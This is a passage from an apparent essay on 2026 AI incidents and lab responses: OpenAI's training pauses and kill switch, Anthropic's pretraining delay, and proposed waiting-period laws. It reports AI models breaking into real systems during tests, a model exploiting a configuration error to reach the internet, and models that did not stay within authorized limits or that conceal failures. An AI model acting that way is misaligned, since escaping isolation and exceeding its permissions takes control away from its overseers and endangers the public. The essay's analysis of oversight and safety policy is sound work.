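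In the weeks after the attack, Anthropic and Meta disclosed that their models, like OpenAI's, had broken into real systems during tests, Axios reported. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR had already documented dozens of further incidents across all the major AI companies. METR wanted companies to log incidents systematically and have the worst investigated in more depth, ideally by independent researchers.

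Independent inquiries could give a rough estimate of how many failures people are missing. Suppose two teams search the same records separately. Each finds 20 failures, and 10 are on both lists. Each team has found half of the failures on the other's list, which suggests a total of about 40, with 10 on neither list. The estimate would be too low if some failures, such as successfully concealed ones, were hard for both teams to find. But it would be better than a count of the incidents that companies choose to publish.

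### OpenAI's two pauses

OpenAI responded to the July incident by pausing reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for good results, on its latest models intended for release. It also held back its largest planned training run and shifted resources towards safety (Heath, 2026, *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*). The company set clearer rules about who can stop a run. For the most severe alerts, staff now have 30 minutes to show that the alarm is false, and should pause the activity if they can't.

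A second test came on 20 September, when a research model in training used a configuration error to gain limited access to the internet. OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days, according to ITHome's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a report on the company's November safety statement. The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель* adds that monitoring software had detected the incident, and that training resumed on 1 October with the models disconnected from the internet. OpenAI has since built a central system that can stop a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene.

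This is the best evidence so far that early warning can work. In May and June, people saw the signs and carried on. In September, after a more visible failure, the monitors were running and OpenAI stopped. Yudkowsky had allowed that a lab might back off, and OpenAI did, though only briefly both times.

The second incident also shows the limits of the first response. A model got past OpenAI's isolation again two months after the break-in, while the company was strengthening that isolation. A 35-second switch helps only if something detects the problem, and it doesn't make the next model less inclined to cause a problem.

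OpenAI also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that the model had not reliably stayed within its authorized limits in internal tests. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, about seven weeks after news of the decision to shelve GPT-6.1. Exame's *Novas IAs já são poderosas demais para serem lançadas* (2026) describes an Axios investigation published a week later, in which employees of OpenAI and Anthropic said that some unreleased models were more capable than any public one and harder to control in internal tests.

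Holding back a model protects the public from its faults, but the model remains inside the lab, where the takeover in Cotra's scenario starts. Anthropic told Axios that keeping a system in-house does not remove the risk.

### Anthropic's delay

On 12 September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published "We Must Pace the Frontier", which called for the most advanced labs to slow development. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, publicly agreed. In a second part on 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had postponed the start of its next model's pretraining from November to January. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from a huge body of data. According to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026), Amodei thought a complete halt was neither feasible nor desirable, but wanted the industry to slow to a safe pace.

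The delay is weaker evidence for early warning than OpenAI's pauses. Amodei wrote that it was "not due to any safety or security incidents" (quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*). He described it as a decision to hold the company to a higher standard of alignment and security. The summer's incidents may well have made that decision easier, but a company can take such a precaution without a failure prompting it.

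In the same passage, he called six weeks very substantial because the gaps between labs are small. The top American labs usually stay within a few months of one another, and Chinese models seldom trail them by more than 6–12 months. If a lab leads by three months, a six-week pause uses up about half its lead. The close race that protects against a single winner therefore also means that a lab gives up more of its lead when it heeds a warning. Smaller research projects continued during the delay, so the lab lost less ground but also gained less time to act.

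The opinion blog Tech Trenches objects in *Same Song, New Ticker* that nobody outside Anthropic can check the delay, because the company's own documents are the only source for both the original date and the new one. The writer still believes Anthropic moved something, because its investor prospectus, filed in October, had already disclosed a delay of more than a month, and a false statement there would carry legal risk. But the company alone decides when its safety work is good enough to end the pause. This is a fair criticism of the pause as a safeguard, and it applies equally to OpenAI's.

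### Buying time by law

Anthropic is also trying out a rule that bars it from using a new frontier model to improve later models for 14 days after training ends, except for safety and security work. Amodei wants the law to require a wait of about 60–90 days whenever a new model is much more capable than earlier ones. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) lists his other proposals, which include risk assessments before training, outside testing, and independent experts working inside the labs. Regulators could block a model that fell short of the safety standard for its level of ability.

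The waiting period addresses the weakest part of the early-warning claim. Suppose AI becomes able to build its own successor in a month. There could then be twelve generations a year, and people would have about 30 days to study each. If each model had to wait 60 days before working on the next, a generation would take three months, and there would be four a year. Smooth progress keeps the steps between models small, but only a rule of this kind guarantees time between them. The rule would work only if labs could not use the exemption for safety research to continue ordinary research, and if foreign labs did not overtake them.

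A few hours after Amodei's second essay, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed a different approach, a flexible limit on how far AI may surpass people that would rise as safety methods improved. A company would have to show that it could manage the risks of one level of ability before moving to the next. The first test would be whether people could see and understand what the model was doing, so OpenAI's difficulty in monitoring its models would become a reason to stop. But UA.News notes that OpenAI doesn't explain what the government would do or what would happen to a company that broke the rules.

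In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, calls even Anthropic's standard of responsible practice "woefully inadequate". He thinks a company that races towards superintelligence to set a good example also encourages everyone else to race. Other critics suspect that Anthropic wants rules that would protect it from competitors. Either criticism of the company's strategy could be right without counting against the waiting period, which would slow Anthropic too.

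The American government has not taken up the idea of slowing down. Donald Trump was skeptical of it in September and said late that month that he would never "stifle" AI, according to the Associated Press. On 29 September he and the heads of six technology companies signed a voluntary accord on internal controls and outside auditors, which has no legal force. Some states have been more active. Alabama's attorney general sent OpenAI a subpoena over the Hugging Face incident in August, and other states told the company to preserve its documents.

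These inquiries may establish who was at fault in July, but they are much less likely to determine how long a lab must wait before its next model. For now, each company decides that for itself. Amodei, whose company has made more voluntary promises than most, wrote that the only way to ensure everyone complies is "to enshrine it in law".
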